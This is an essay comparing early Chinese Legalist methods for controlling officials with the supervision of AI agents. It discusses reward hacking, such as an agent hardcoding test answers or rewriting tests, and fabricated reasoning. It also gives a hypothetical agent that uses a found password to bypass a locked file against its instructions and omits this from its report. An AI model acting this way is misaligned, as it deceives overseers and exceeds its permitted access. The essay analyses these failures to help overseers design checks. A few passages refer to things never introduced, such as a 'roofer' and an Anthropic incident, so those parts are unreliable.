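# Judging capable AI agents by their results: lessons from early Chinese bureaucratic control

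## Background on Legalist administration and the supervision of AI agents

Legalism is the usual English name for a current of Chinese political thought from the fourth and third centuries BCE. Its main figures, Shang Yang, Shen Buhai, Shen Dao and Han Fei, wanted rulers to govern by fixed, impersonal standards instead of by their own opinion of the people who served them. Much of their thought concerns officials. A ruler could not follow an official's work from day to day, so Han Fei advised him to have the official state what he would do, compare the results with that statement, and reward or punish him according to whether they matched.

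People who train and supervise AI agents face a similar choice between judging the finished work and judging the steps that led to it. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps by reading files, running commands, checking the results and choosing the next action. Historians of China and AI researchers have studied the two cases separately, so any parallel between them is an inference that needs its own support.

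### The overseer's problem

Suppose a king puts an official in charge of a county ten days' ride from the capital. In autumn the official sends half the usual grain and writes that hail ruined the harvest. The official knows whether this is true or he sold the other half, but the king does not, and an official with a family to enrich may not want what the king wants. The king can send a second man to look at the fields, but then he has to trust that man's report. He can also go himself, but he can't do that for forty counties.

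A king has trouble controlling an official when their interests differ and the king cannot fully judge the official's work. Neither condition would matter much alone. A devoted official would send the grain even if the king knew nothing about crops, and a greedy one could not keep any back if the king could see into every granary. Economists call this combination the principal–agent problem. The principal is the overseer, who assigns and judges the work, and the agent does it.

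Goldin (2013), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a companion to Han Fei's philosophy, explains that by Han Fei's time states had grown too large and complex for a ruler to oversee in person. The ruler needed ministers, but Han Fei thought ministers served themselves. He called private interest *si* and the ruler's interest *gong*. Modern writers often translate *gong* as "public", which Goldin thinks is misleading, since ancient China had nothing like the modern idea of a public interest. He is wary even of reading it as the general interests of the state, because a particular ruler's interests need not coincide with those. Similarly, AI agents that do as they are told solve their overseer's problem, but don't necessarily serve anyone else's interests.

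The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* quotes Han Fei on why a ruler could not simply appoint honest people. He reckoned that there were no more than ten honest and trustworthy candidates for hundreds of posts.

An AI agent can know more about its work than the person who assigned it. For example, the agent may have gone through four hundred files while the person has read only a one-page summary. Their aims can also differ without anything like greed on the agent's part, because training fits the agent to a score that may only roughly match what its makers intended.

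### Appointed officials and their theorists

Earlier rulers had less choice in whom they employed. Between 770 and 453 BCE, by the Stanford Encyclopedia's dates, the great majority of officials came from hereditary ministerial families. These families fought one another, and few remained by the end of the fifth century BCE. As they declined, members of the lower nobility, the *shi* or "men of service", moved up into government. Massed infantry of peasant conscripts also replaced the aristocrats' chariots, and to conscript, feed and tax peasants, a state needed people in every district who could count and write. In the Warring States period (453–221 BCE), these changes produced rival territorial states with central governments and appointed staff.

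Followers of Confucius thought a ruler should choose officials by their moral reputation among their peers. The *Book of Lord Shang*, the collection attributed to Shang Yang, objects that a man's reputation comes from his partisans, who will naturally say he is able when asked. This objection applies well beyond ancient China, to measures that the people being assessed can manufacture for themselves.

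Shang Yang (died 338 BCE) was the chief reformer of Qin, the western state that later conquered the other states. He replaced its hereditary order with ranks of merit, which eventually numbered twenty. A soldier could earn rank by taking enemy heads, which were easy to count, and rank brought economic, social and legal privileges. The reforms made him enemies among the nobility, who later had him torn apart by chariots.

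Shen Buhai (died 337 BCE) served as chancellor of the smaller state of Hán (not to be confused with the later Han dynasty). He wrote about managing officials, and scholars associate him most with *xingming* ("performance and title"), the practice of matching an official's results to his post. Fewer than three dozen fragments of his book survive.

Han Fei (died 233 BCE) belonged to Hán's ruling family but sought a career in Qin, where he died after his rival Li Si entrapped him. The *Han Feizi*, a fifty-five-chapter book under his name, is the fullest statement of the tradition. In it he presents himself as combining Shang Yang's standards for the population with Shen Buhai's techniques for handling ministers. Goldin, in *Persistent Misconceptions about Chinese "Legalism"*, calls this account self-serving, because both predecessors wrote about much more than the one idea Han Fei credits to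 each.

Qin completed its conquests in 221 BCE, and its empire lasted until 207. The Han dynasty (206 BCE to 220 CE) adopted many Qin practices and institutions, so early Han laws and records are part of the same administrative history.

None of these thinkers called himself a Legalist. The Chinese term, *fajia*, goes back to Sima Tan, a Han court historian who died in 110 BCE and used it to classify earlier philosophies. Librarians later made it a catalogue heading. *Fa* chiefly means "method" or "standard" rather than "law", and early writers illustrated it with tools such as the compass, which lets anyone check whether a thing is round. Goldin would drop the English label because he thinks most people use it to mean Han Fei. The Stanford Encyclopedia prefers "the *fa* tradition" but keeps the thinkers grouped because their surviving texts have enough in common. The grouping holds up at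 least on the control of officials, since Goldin himself reads both Shen Dao and Han Fei as using *fa* for an impersonal way of fixing rewards and punishments by merit. "Legalist" does no great harm as a familiar name as long as readers don't take it to refer mainly to law.

### Advice, rules and histories

Readers can easily confuse what Han Fei recommended with the system Chinese officials actually lived under. Three kinds of evidence are relevant, and they are useful for different purposes.

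The Legalist thinkers' books are advice, so they show what someone wanted a ruler to do. The *Han Feizi* needs careful reading even for this, because scholars have long doubted that Han Fei wrote all of it, and Goldin warns that what he said varied with his audience. Most chapters address kings, but at least one addresses ministers, on the difficulties of persuading a king.

The book also tells many stories, including one about the Duke of Xue, chancellor of the state of Qi, whose king had lost his queen and had ten favourites to choose from. The duke wanted to recommend the woman the king already preferred, so he gave the king ten pairs of jade earrings, one finer than the others, and the next day recommended the woman wearing the finest pair. Van Els and Queen open *Anecdotes in Early China* with this story and point out that other versions exist, one of them less than half as long. Writers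 of the period drew on a common stock of such anecdotes to win arguments, and it is often doubtful whether the events took place. The story is good evidence that Han Fei's readers worried about subordinates who study the ruler's wishes, but poor evidence of what happened in Qi's royal household.

Some of the morals may not be Han Fei's either. In *The Mastery of Miscellanea*, Du (2020) examines six chapters, nearly a third of the *Han Feizi*, in which short precepts on rulership precede long collections of anecdotes. The precepts often fit the anecdotes poorly. Du argues that in many cases compilers added the precepts later, as a kind of index to stories they already had.

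In 1975 archaeologists at Shuihudi, in Hubei province, uncovered bamboo slips containing Qin rules on farming, markets, forced labour and the duties of officials. The Hubei Provincial Museum's *Qin Bamboo Slips Excavated in Shuihudi, Yunmeng* (2026) describes them as the first systematic discovery of Qin legal codes. Before such finds, historians had to infer Qin law largely from Legalist books. In a statement for the University of Notre Dame's *Law, Justice, and Empire in Comparative Perspective Series* (2022), Goldin observed that the laws and the books conflict on several points, including whether a person's status should change what the law requires of him. He considers the Legalist thinkers' influence on the legal system far from clear, so a passage in the *Han Feizi* cannot be assumed to match Qin law.

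A statute alone doesn't show what clerks did. At Liye, in Hunan province, excavations between 2002 and 2005 uncovered more than 38,000 pieces of wood, nearly half of them with writing, apparently from the archive of a Qin county. Staack (2023), in *The pragmatics of standardization*, compared some of them with a Qin ordinance on the format of official tablets. A tablet with five columns of writing had to be about 4.4 cm wide, one with three columns about 3.5 cm, and a clerk who missed the width by more than 0.23 cm owed a fine of two suits of armour. Staack found 25 complete tablets that the rule seemed to cover. All 25 missed the required width by more than the tolerance, and most were too narrow, which would have saved wood. Yet all were within half a centimetre of the standard length. The clerks evidently followed the rule on length because it mattered for their work, perhaps because tablets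 had to fit a container, and disregarded the rule on width.

Some scholars think the ordinance applied only to documents for the imperial court. If so, the county clerks did not violate it. Staack thinks the broader reading is more likely but cannot rule out the narrow one. Under either reading, the ordinance is evidence of what the government required of someone, while registers, including the figures behind the annual accounts that local officials submitted for assessment, are evidence of what someone wrote down.

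The main narrative source for much of the Warring States period, and often the only one, is the *Shiji* (*Records of the Historian*) by Sima Qian, who was born almost two centuries after Shang Yang died. Sima Qian describes Qin as a half-barbarian backwater until the reforms of the fourth century BCE made it great. *Biases and Their Sources* (Pines 2005) compares this account with archaeological finds. Qin nobles were buried with the same graded sets of ritual vessels as nobles further east, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Qin was half-barbarian. Pines doesn't think Sima Qian invented the story. He suggests, while admitting that this is speculative, that someone at the reforming rulers' court had already disparaged the preceding centuries to make the reforms look better.

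If he is right, the standard account of Legalist success rests in part on a report by the people it credits. But Pines considers the annals of Qin from the reform era onward perhaps the most reliable part of the *Shiji* for the period, so the doubt mainly concerns how bad things were before the reforms.

### Judging an AI agent by its result or by its steps

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong postage on parcels sent abroad, and someone asks an AI agent to fix the code. The shop has ten automatic tests, each of which runs the program on an order and compares the calculated postage with the correct amount.

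Outcome-based supervision means judging the agent by its final result. For a bug fix with ten tests, the judge runs the tests and gives full marks if all ten pass. Process-based supervision means judging the agent's steps. The judge checks whether the agent reproduced the fault, traced it to a cause, changed the code responsible and left the tests alone.

Now suppose the agent never finds the fault, and instead adds ten lines that return the right postage for exactly the ten orders in the tests. Judged by results alone, this is a perfect repair, though anyone competent who reads the steps will see the trick. The tests are partly to blame, since an eleventh order that the agent had never seen would probably have exposed the trick without anybody reading the steps. The opposite failure is also possible. The agent may work sensibly throughout but misread one row of a price table near the end,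 so that someone judging the steps gives it high marks while customers go on paying the wrong amount.

A judgment of either kind can serve as a check on finished work, as when the shop rejects a bad repair, or as a reward in training. Only its use in training changes the agent.

The usual method for that is reinforcement learning. The program attempts a task, a person or another program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the first program so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such training goes wrong, distinguishes three sources for the score, or reward: a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, another AI system acting as judge, and an automatic check, such as a test suite or a program that compares a mathematical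 answer with the known solution. The last kind, called a verifiable reward, takes little computation and isn't swayed by persuasive wording. Han Fei similarly wanted his ruler to apply standards without regard to his own tastes. The sinologist A. C. Graham remarked that such a ruler "has no functions which could not be performed by an elementary computer" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia).

The trouble is that a check covers only part of what its makers care about. Wang and colleagues write r\* for the true value of an output, which nobody can observe directly, and r̃ for the reward that training actually uses. The gap between them is

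Δ = r\* − r̃.

If r̃ and r\* both range from 0 to 1, an honest repair of the postage code has r̃ = 1 and r\* = 1, so the gap is zero. The ten-line trick also has r̃ = 1, but its true value, r\*, is close to 0, so the gap is close to −1. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to reward is called reward hacking. In training, it happens when the adjustments keep moving the program towards outputs with a high r̃ while r\* falls. Both repairs earn the same reward, so if the trick is easier to find, training will reinforce it more often. A coding agent may go further and rewrite the tests, which the survey lists as typical of such agents.

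Wang and colleagues hypothesize that reward hacking is inevitable when training strongly optimizes a simplified score. Even if they are wrong, an agent cannot learn the difference between two kinds of behaviour from a score that is the same for both.

A flawed test therefore does more harm as a training reward than as a check, because it can teach the agent a bad habit that it brings to later jobs, rather than just letting one bad repair through. Rewards for officials did something of both, since they recognized past work and showed onlookers what would be rewarded. But Han Fei did not expect them to change what officials wanted. Goldin notes that the *Han Feizi* treats people's likes and dislikes as something for the ruler to exploit, and any attempt to reform them as a mistake. The comparison with officials is weaker here, because reinforcement learning changes the agent itself.

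Judging the steps works for the postage job, but agents now take on much larger jobs. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The log of such a task can run to many hundreds of actions, and whether a deletion near the end is sensible or ruinous may depend on something the agent read near the beginning. Following it all carefully could take longer than doing the work by hand, so the agent would save no time. The overseer can read the agent's explanation of what it did instead. But Wang and colleagues say that training on final answers encourages fabricated reasoning, among other things, so an overseer who relies on the explanation is in much the same position as the king with his letter about the hail.

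## Asking for a claim and setting the limits of the job

Han Fei explains how a ruler should match results with claims in "The Two Handles", the seventh chapter of his book. Burton Watson's translation, which Terebess' *Han Feizi* reproduces, calls the handles punishment (mutilation and death) and favour (honours and rewards). Han Fei warns the ruler to keep both in his own hands, since ministers who can reward and punish people will end up controlling those people, and then the ruler. He then explains that when to use each handle depends on what the minister said before starting work.

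### The proposal, the task and the result

Ministers make proposals. The ruler gives each minister a task based on what he proposed and holds him to finishing it. At the end, the ruler compares the result with the task and the task with the original proposal. He rewards the minister if they all match and punishes him if they don't.

Say a magistrate offers to dig a canal that will water three hundred fields by spring, and the ruler tells him to go ahead. In spring someone counts the fields. If the canal waters only two hundred, the result falls short of the task. If the magistrate has meanwhile talked his way into building a road, he fails even if the road is good, because the task no longer matches his offer. The ruler can judge this without knowing anything about canals, as long as he has a clear statement from the magistrate, an honest count, and either a good memory or a good clerk.

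Han Fei gives nearly the same procedure in chapter 5, using the image of a contract tally. Two parties to an agreement would split a tally and keep half each, so neither could secretly change the terms afterwards. In Project Gutenberg's Chinese text, *韩非子* (2007), the ruler holds a tally, and reward and punishment depend on whether it fits.

The claim has to come before the work, and the best argument for this is in chapter 41 of the *Han Feizi 韓非子* (Chinese Notes text). An archer who shoots sharp arrows at random will always hit something, even a point as fine as the tip of a hair, but nobody calls him a good shot. Only a master can be sure of hitting a five-inch target at ten paces. Han Fei thinks that rulers who admire clever talk and bold behaviour without setting a practical target are admiring random shots. An official who waits until after the harvest to say what harvest he intended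 has shown no more skill than the first archer.

Han Fei also worried that ministers would propose whatever the ruler seemed to want. In chapter 8 of the Terebess text, he tells the ruler to be "silent as though in a drunken stupor" and let the others speak first.

### What the term means

The Chinese name for this procedure, *xingming*, has caused trouble because scribes wrote its first half in two ways, as 形 ("form" or "shape") and as 刑 ("punishment"). Sima Qian uses 刑 in his short life of Shen Buhai, in Chinese Text Project's *lao zi han fei lie zhuan*. Read literally, that spelling gives "punishments and names", which sounds like a doctrine of criminal law. The mistake is easy to make in chapter 7, where 刑 is also the word for the first of the two handles. But in chapter 5 Han Fei has the ruler compare 形 with names in one passage and 刑 with names a little later, and he plainly means the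 same comparison, so the spelling alone can't settle the meaning.

Watson, in *Han Feizi*, translates the term as "forms and names" and traces it to the School of Names, logicians who wanted the name of a thing to correspond exactly to the thing itself. According to Watson, Han Fei dropped the abstract side and used "form" for a man's actual performance in office and "name" for his title, his list of duties or the proposals he had made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates the term as "performance and title".

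The range of things "name" covers matters more than its English translation. Han Fei uses *xingming* both for holding an official to the duties the ruler wrote for his office and for holding a minister to what he promised in his own proposal, and he wants to catch different faults in each case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Goldin compares the arrangement to a modern call for bids, in which a client describes some work, contractors offer to do it on stated terms, and the client holds the winner to the offer. The comparison highlights an odd feature of the doctrine, that the person who does the work also writes much of the standard for judging it. It fits less well in other respects. A minister makes his proposal from an office he already holds, so there may be no rival bidder whose better offer would expose a weak one. He can also be punished for achieving more than he proposed,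 while a client doesn't usually punish a contractor for doing better work than agreed.

### When a large success is a fault

Han Fei's ruler does punish the roofer. He punishes a minister who makes big claims but produces small results, and Han Fei specifies that the offence is the mismatch, not the small result. The ruler also punishes a minister whose results are greater than he claimed. Han Fei grants that the ruler likes great results, but considers the discrepancy a fault "too serious to be outweighed by great accomplishments" (Terebess).

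An official promises an amount *c* and delivers an amount *r*. An overseer who judges by results alone looks only at *r*, while Han Fei's ruler looks at the gap between the two amounts, |*r* − *c*|. If the official promised 1,000 measures of grain, the ruler would count a delivery of either 600 or 1,400 as wrong by 400.

Han Fei gives little argument in chapter 7 for punishing a man over 400 extra measures of grain, beyond the size of the harm. One plausible reason is that the ruler plans with the figures he receives. If he expects 1,000 measures, he may march a smaller army or buy grain from a neighbour, and learn too late that he didn't need to. Another is that a minister who regularly surprises everyone with success gains admiration that the ruler had no part in. Han Fei does say that ministers who stick to their duties and speak accurately will be unable to form cliques.

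Han Fei has a stronger example in chapter 18, "Facing South". A minister asks for a small sum, the ruler is impressed and approves the project, and the minister then spends a great deal. Even if the project works, Han Fei counts the proposal as made in bad faith and, in Watson's translation, refuses the minister any reward. He adds that an undertaking succeeds only if it brings in much and costs little. A ruler who counts only the income can lose twice what he gains and still believe he has profited.

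Watson had to replace "must" (必) with "not" (不) in Han Fei's text to translate the line as denying a reward. Without that change, the line seems to promise that successful work must earn one. The next lines support Watson's reading, because Han Fei requires a minister whose earlier and later words disagree to be punished even if the work succeeded.

The example also shows a weakness in the rule. A minister who understates his costs gets approval for a project that the ruler might have refused. A minister who understates his results makes his own project look worse, so he may have misled the ruler in his planning, but he hasn't tricked him into approving it. Punishing both men alike is easy to administer, but it is much harder to justify in the second case, and it gives an official who has met his promise a reason to stop work or hide the surplus.

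### Answering for silence

A minister who expects punishment for any mismatch might decide never to propose anything. Han Fei anticipated this, and in chapter 18 he makes ministers answerable for silence as well as speech. A minister is at fault if his argument is incoherent or offers nothing that anyone could verify, and also if he holds an important post and stays silent to avoid responsibility.

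In Watson's translation, the ruler asks the silent minister why he is holding back. The Chinese phrase literally refers to what the man would "take or leave", which suggests the ruler is asking more specifically which course he would choose. Once the minister answers, the ruler can hold him to what he said.

If a ruler punished only unfounded speech, his ministers would keep quiet. If he punished only silence, they would warn him about everything so that nobody could later accuse them of withholding a warning. If he punishes both, a minister's safest course is to say what he knows and can support, at least if the ruler can tell whether the minister has done so.

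Han Fei also describes how one minister can silence the rest. Before presenting a plan, the minister tells the ruler that anyone who questions it will do so out of jealousy. The ruler remembers this and discounts every objection, and the other ministers soon stop objecting. So besides writing down the claim and waiting for the result, a ruler should hear a proposal's critics before he accepts it.

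### The edge of the office

Besides comparing words with results, the ruler also keeps officials to their own duties, as the most famous story in chapter 7 shows. Marquis Zhao of Hán got drunk and fell asleep, and the keeper of his hat, seeing that he was cold, laid a robe over him. The marquis woke up pleased and asked who had covered him. When his attendants told him, he punished both the keeper of the robe, for neglecting his duty, and the keeper of the hat, for doing another man's. Han Fei adds that the marquis disliked the cold but thought it more dangerous for officials to do each other's jobs.

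According to Sima Qian, in the Chinese Text Project text, Shen Buhai was Marquis Zhao's chancellor, so the story places the doctrine at the court where its best-known proponent served. That is rather neat, and the story is better evidence of what Han Fei taught than of anything that happened in Hán. But Han Fei chose it well, because nobody could suspect the keeper of the hat of plotting, and the result was exactly what the marquis would have wanted. If the marquis had judged only by his own warmth, he would have rewarded the man. He discovered the trespass only because he asked who had done it.

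Han Fei would have the ruler punish an official whose results don't match his words, but execute one who oversteps his office. He treats exceeding the job as worse than doing it badly. In chapter 5 he combines the two ideas in one sentence, saying that the ruler matches performance with title and executes anyone who acts on his own authority.

Chapter 34 of the *Han Feizi* tells a similar story set in a household. Wu Qi, a general and reformer, showed his wife a woven band and told her to make one just like it. Hers came out much finer. She explained that she had used the same materials and only put in more work. Wu Qi replied that this was not what he had told her to do, and sent her back to her family. When her father came to plead for her, Wu Qi said that there were no empty words in his house. In another version in the same chapter, the band was too narrow. Divorce is harsh in either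 case, but in the first version Wu Qi also lost a good weaver, only for the sake of consistency.

The bluntest statement comes from the *Guanzi*, a collection of essays from the fourth to the second centuries BCE named after a much earlier minister. Its forty-fifth chapter, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, urges the ruler to execute a minister for any unauthorized action, even a successful one, and to pardon a minister who fails while strictly following orders. Chapter 7 of the *Han Feizi* also punishes the minister who succeeds without permission, but it does not spare an obedient minister who falls short of his promise.

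Han Fei tells a similar story about the sage king Shun in chapter 19 of the Chinese text. Shun ordered his officers to drain a great flood, and killed one who had achieved results before the order reached him. Shun's successor Yu beheaded a lord who came late to an assembly. Han Fei concludes that the ancients valued acting exactly as ordered, neither sooner nor later.

Under *xingming*, the ruler judges a man's promise and his result, checks that he stayed within his office, and largely ignores the steps he takes inside it. In chapter 8, Han Fei tells the ruler to leave ministers to do things by themselves rather than direct the work, so this isn't process-based supervision in the usual sense. It isn't pure outcome-based supervision either, because the same result, such as a warm marquis or a drained field, can bring a man a reward or a death sentence, depending on what he promised and whose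 job it was.

### An emergency outside the job

The keeper of the hat could have stayed within his job without much harm, since the ruler would only have been cold during his nap. A harder case is a magistrate whose county is ten days' ride from the capital. The harvest fails, people begin to starve, and the state granary in the county town is full. Han Fei covers this situation almost exactly in chapter 9. In the Terebess translation, all orders to release emergency funds or open the granaries must come from the ruler, who should never let ministers hand out relief on their own. The magistrate would therefore have to wait at least twenty days for a rider to bring back permission while people starved.

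The case for making the magistrate wait is better than it first looks, because a kind magistrate and an ambitious one look the same from the capital when both are feeding the hungry. Chapter 7 tells the story of Tian Chang, a minister in Qi who won the love of the common people by giving out grain in an extra-large measure. In 481 BCE he assassinated his ruler, Duke Jian.

A helper may also see too little of the situation. Han Fei tells of a commander who asked for a drink during a battle. His attendant, out of affection, brought him wine and told him it wasn't wine. The commander got drunk, and his king had to call off the next day's fighting and executed the commander. Han Fei calls this a small loyalty that destroys a greater one. An official who covers for a colleague can also hide the colleague's neglect. If the marquis had simply enjoyed the robe, he might never have noticed that its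 keeper wasn't doing his job.

The objection to the strict rule is that following it can leave a county full of dead people. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends the rule by comparing the state to an army, where keeping the chain of command intact matters more than having the best man at the top. But armies also give officers standing orders for when they lose contact with headquarters. Han Fei's own image of the good minister, in chapter 6, also fits the strict rule badly. He compares the minister to a hand, which looks after the head and feet, and must relieve cold and heat and fend off a sword that comes close to the body. But in the same passage he wants the minister to wait for orders with an open mind. The keeper of the hat was punished because he relieved the cold, as a hand should, without waiting for orders.

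Together, chapters 7 and 18 allow an official to report trouble outside his office but do nothing else about it. The keeper of the hat could have woken the keeper of the robe. Han Fei allows more in chapter 41, in the Chinese Notes text. If no law or order covers a situation, and someone sees a way to respond to events or gain an advantage, the ruler should take up his proposal and hold him to the result, with a large benefit if his words prove right and a heavy penalty if they don't. This lets people deal with new problems without letting them act first and explain later. It doesn't help the magistrate, because the man who would have to approve the proposal is ten days away.

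If an official who acts in an emergency has to rely on the ruler to forgive him afterwards, he has no rule to follow, because he must guess how the ruler will feel. A story in chapter 12 of the Han Feizi shows the problem, though Han Fei tells it to warn people who advise rulers. Mi Zixia, a favourite of the lord of Wei, heard one night that his mother was ill. He took the lord's carriage by pretending to have permission, an offence for which the law prescribed cutting off the feet. The lord praised his devotion to his mother. Years later, when Mi Zixia had lost his looks and the lord's affection, the lord held the same ride against him. Han Fei remarks that only the lord's feelings had changed, not Mi Zixia's conduct.

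The ruler could instead write the exception in advance. For example, if the price of grain in the county market triples, the magistrate may release up to a tenth of the store against written receipts, and he must send a rider to the capital the same day. Opening the granary on those terms is then part of his job, and the ruler can judge it like any other work, by asking traders about the price and counting the grain that remains. Other people must be able to check the trigger later, or officials will be able to claim an emergency whenever they want. A modest limit also keeps a mistaken or dishonest decision from emptying the granary.

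None of this helps in an unforeseen emergency. The overseer must then either accept the harm that strict limits may cause or trust the official's judgment, and the *Guanzi* passage at least makes clear which its author would choose.

### What an AI agent should state before it starts

Han Fei was writing about ambitious men at court, so applying his ideas to AI agents is an inference. But people who give work to an agent often begin with a request much vaguer than he would have accepted. A user who says "Fix the postage" has told the agent what they are unhappy about, but not how to judge whether the work is finished or what the agent may access or change along the way.

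For the online shop that overcharges on parcels sent abroad, the agent could commit to terms like these before it starts. It will correct the charge on foreign parcels. The corrected code will pass the ten existing tests and charge the right amount on twenty further orders that the shop picks and does not show the agent. The agent will edit only the shipping code, not the tests, and will spend no more than a fixed sum on computing. It is 80% confident that the fault lies in the shipping code and not in the carrier's price list, and if the price list is wrong, it will stop and report this.

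The first sentence names the deliverable. "Correct the charge" is a claim that can turn out false, while almost any change could be said to "improve the postage system." The test serves the same purpose as Han Fei's five-inch target, and it has to be set before the agent starts work. Keeping the twenty orders from the agent also ensures that a repair that merely memorizes ten right answers will fail. The limit on spending is meant to keep the agent from acting like the minister who asks for a little money and then uses a lot.

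An agent's permissions set the limits of its job. A useful list covers what the agent may read, change and delete, whom it may contact, and what it should do when it reaches a limit. The last item is easy to forget. If an agent finds a file locked and its instructions don't cover what to do next, looking for another way in may be the most direct route to finishing the task.

Han Fei makes no allowance for stated uncertainty. A minister who thought his canal had an 80% chance of working could promise it and risk punishment, or stay silent and risk punishment for that. Stating the probability gives him, or an AI agent, an honest third option. Overseers can check these estimates across many jobs, though a single job proves very little. If an agent accepts a hundred jobs at 80% confidence, about eighty should succeed. If only sixty do, it is over-claiming, and if ninety-eight do, it is under-claiming.

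Responsibility for silence also applies fairly well to AI agents. Suppose that while repairing the postage code, the agent opens a file of customers' addresses and finds that anyone on the internet can read it. Its final report describes a perfect repair but doesn't mention the file. Under chapter 18, that omission is a fault in its own right. The shop's owner is also better placed than a king to catch it, because the log records which files the agent opened. The log can't prove that the agent recognized the danger, but the owner can use it to decide which files to ask about.

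The exposed file is also an emergency outside the job. Under strict limits, the agent would report it and wait, possibly all weekend, while strangers copy the addresses. A sensible exception might let it switch off public access, but not delete or move anything, and require it to record the old setting and alert a named person at once. The exception allows only a reversible step because the agent may have misunderstood. If a delivery company collects the addresses from that page every night, for example, someone can restore access in a minute.

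### When an agent goes past its limits

Stating limits doesn't make an agent keep to them. Suppose the shop's agent tries to open the carrier's price list and finds it locked. Its instructions are to stop at a locked file and report it. Instead it finds a manager's password in an old settings file, opens the price list and finishes the repair. All thirty orders come out right, and the price list is unchanged.

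Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An overseer who looked only at results might have done nothing more. Like Marquis Zhao, the company treated the overstepping as a problem separate from the harm done, but its remedy was different and in one way better. The king has to rely on the fear of punishment because a magistrate who lives next to the granary can always break the lock, whereas the people who run an AI agent can often remove its access altogether. However, an agent with very little access can do very little work.

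The owner could also test for this habit before giving the agent real work, using a copy of the shop that contains a locked file and a job that the file would make easier. If the agent opens the file anyway, it has gone beyond its job, as the keeper of the hat did. If its final report leaves out the password, it is also at fault for not reporting what it did. A pass proves less than a failure, because the real shop may have a kind of lock that the copy didn't.

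Rejecting an agent that fails such a trial is more like refusing to appoint a man than punishing him for what he did in office. Han Fei's ruler could not stage a test of how a future chancellor would handle a locked granary, and the nearest substitute was a junior post. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Han Fei wanted chief ministers to rise from local office so that a ruler had seen how a man handled a small job before giving him a large one.

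## Tying reward and punishment to the claim

### What the matching rule rewards

Han Fei's rule of matching results to claims works badly when officials choose how much to promise and can hide whatever is left over.

Suppose a district will produce between 80 and 120 cartloads of grain, with every amount in that range equally likely. The official has to make his claim before he knows the harvest. The ruler counts a delivery within 5 cartloads of the claim as a match, and the official has a barn that the ruler doesn't know about.

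A claim of 85 is always safe. The worst harvest, 80, is close enough to count, and after a harvest of 120 the official delivers 85 and keeps 35 in the barn. A claim of 100 succeeds only if the harvest reaches 95, which happens 62.5% of the time. For any claim *c* from 85 to 120, the chance of a match is

(125 − *c*) / 40,

so each extra cartload he promises costs the official 2.5 percentage points of safety. He will say 85, although his honest estimate is 100.

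Paying more for larger claims may not be enough to persuade him to make one. At one coin per cartload promised, a claim of 85 brings him 85 coins for certain, while a claim of 100 brings him 62.5 on average, even before the ruler punishes him for the misses.

Most of the damage comes from being able to hide surplus grain in the barn. If the ruler could see the whole harvest, a claim of 85 would match only harvests between 80 and 90, a 25% chance, and every other claim up to 115 would do equally well. With a more realistic harvest, in which amounts near 100 are the most likely, 100 would be the best claim. So Han Fei's insistence on punishing surpluses makes some sense, but only for a ruler who can find them. An AI agent can hold back a surplus by stopping work. If it has promised to fix ten faults out of forty and stops after ten, no inspection will reveal how many more it could have fixed.

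### Letting rivals bid

Han Fei could reply that the official has competitors. If the ruler gives the job to whoever makes the most ambitious credible proposal, a man who promises 85 will lose it to one who promises 90.

Heavier punishment stops the bidding at a lower claim. If the losing bidder gets nothing and the punishment for a miss is as large as the reward for a match, a bidder gains by outbidding a rival until the chance of success drops to one half, at a claim of 105. If the punishment is three times the reward, the bidding stops at 95. With light punishments, the winner will have promised more than the district is likely to produce. The ruler can reject implausible bids, but to do that he needs his own estimate of what the district can yield, which the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary.

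Bidding does nothing if there is only one candidate, such as a magistrate who has run the district for ten years and is the only person who knows it. It also fails if the candidates collude, because three officials who agree to bid 85 and take turns at the job are all safer than if they competed.

An overseer could ask several AI agents to bid for a job, but they may all make the same mistake without colluding. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models of late 2025 on 100 hard programming tasks. Before any work began, they asked each model how likely an agent built on it was to succeed. The three models agreed on whether the agents would succeed in 87% of the tasks, but were right in only 13% of those cases. Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 99% chance of success on average, then solved 22% of the tasks. An overseer who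 gave each job to the most confident bidder among these models would mostly be selecting for overconfidence.

### A bonus for promising more

In 1971 the Soviet Union began to introduce a bonus scheme to address much the same problem. Factory managers had good reason to persuade planners that they could produce very little, because a low target was easy to beat. In *The new Soviet incentive model*, Weitzman (1976) worked out how a manager would respond to the scheme.

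The planners set a provisional target *t* and a bonus *B* for meeting it. The factory then chooses its own claim *c*, which can be higher or lower than *t*. When the result *q* is in, the factory receives

*B* + *b*(*c* − *t*) + *a*(*q* − *c*) if *q* reaches *c*,

*B* + *b*(*c* − *t*) − *g*(*c* − *q*) if it does not,

where *a* is smaller than *b*, and *b* is smaller than *g*.

Take *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *g* = 4. The manager earns 2 for each unit the factory promises and delivers, but only 1 for each unit it delivers without having promised it. For each unit it promises but fails to deliver, he earns 2 for the promise and loses 4 for the shortfall. If he knows he can produce 100, claiming 90 earns him 10 less than claiming 100, and claiming 110 earns him 20 less.

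A manager who is unsure can ask what happens if he raises his claim by one unit. If he meets the higher claim, that unit now counts as promised output instead of surplus, and he gains *b* − *a*. If he falls short, he loses *g* − *b*. With *F* as the chance of falling short, he should keep raising the claim until the two balance:

(1 − *F*)(*b* − *a*) = *F*(*g* − *b*), which gives *F* = (*b* − *a*) / (*g* − *a*).

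With these numbers, *F* is one third. For output spread evenly between 80 and 120, the best claim is a third of the way up the range, at about 93.

That is still below the average of 100, but because the planners chose the coefficients, they know that the manager thinks he has a two-thirds chance of meeting his claim, and they can plan accordingly. They can also move the claim by changing the coefficients. Weitzman reports that the Soviet rules required *g* to be at least 30% above *b*, and *a* at least 30% below it. If both differ from *b* by exactly 30%, *F* is one half and the manager claims 100.

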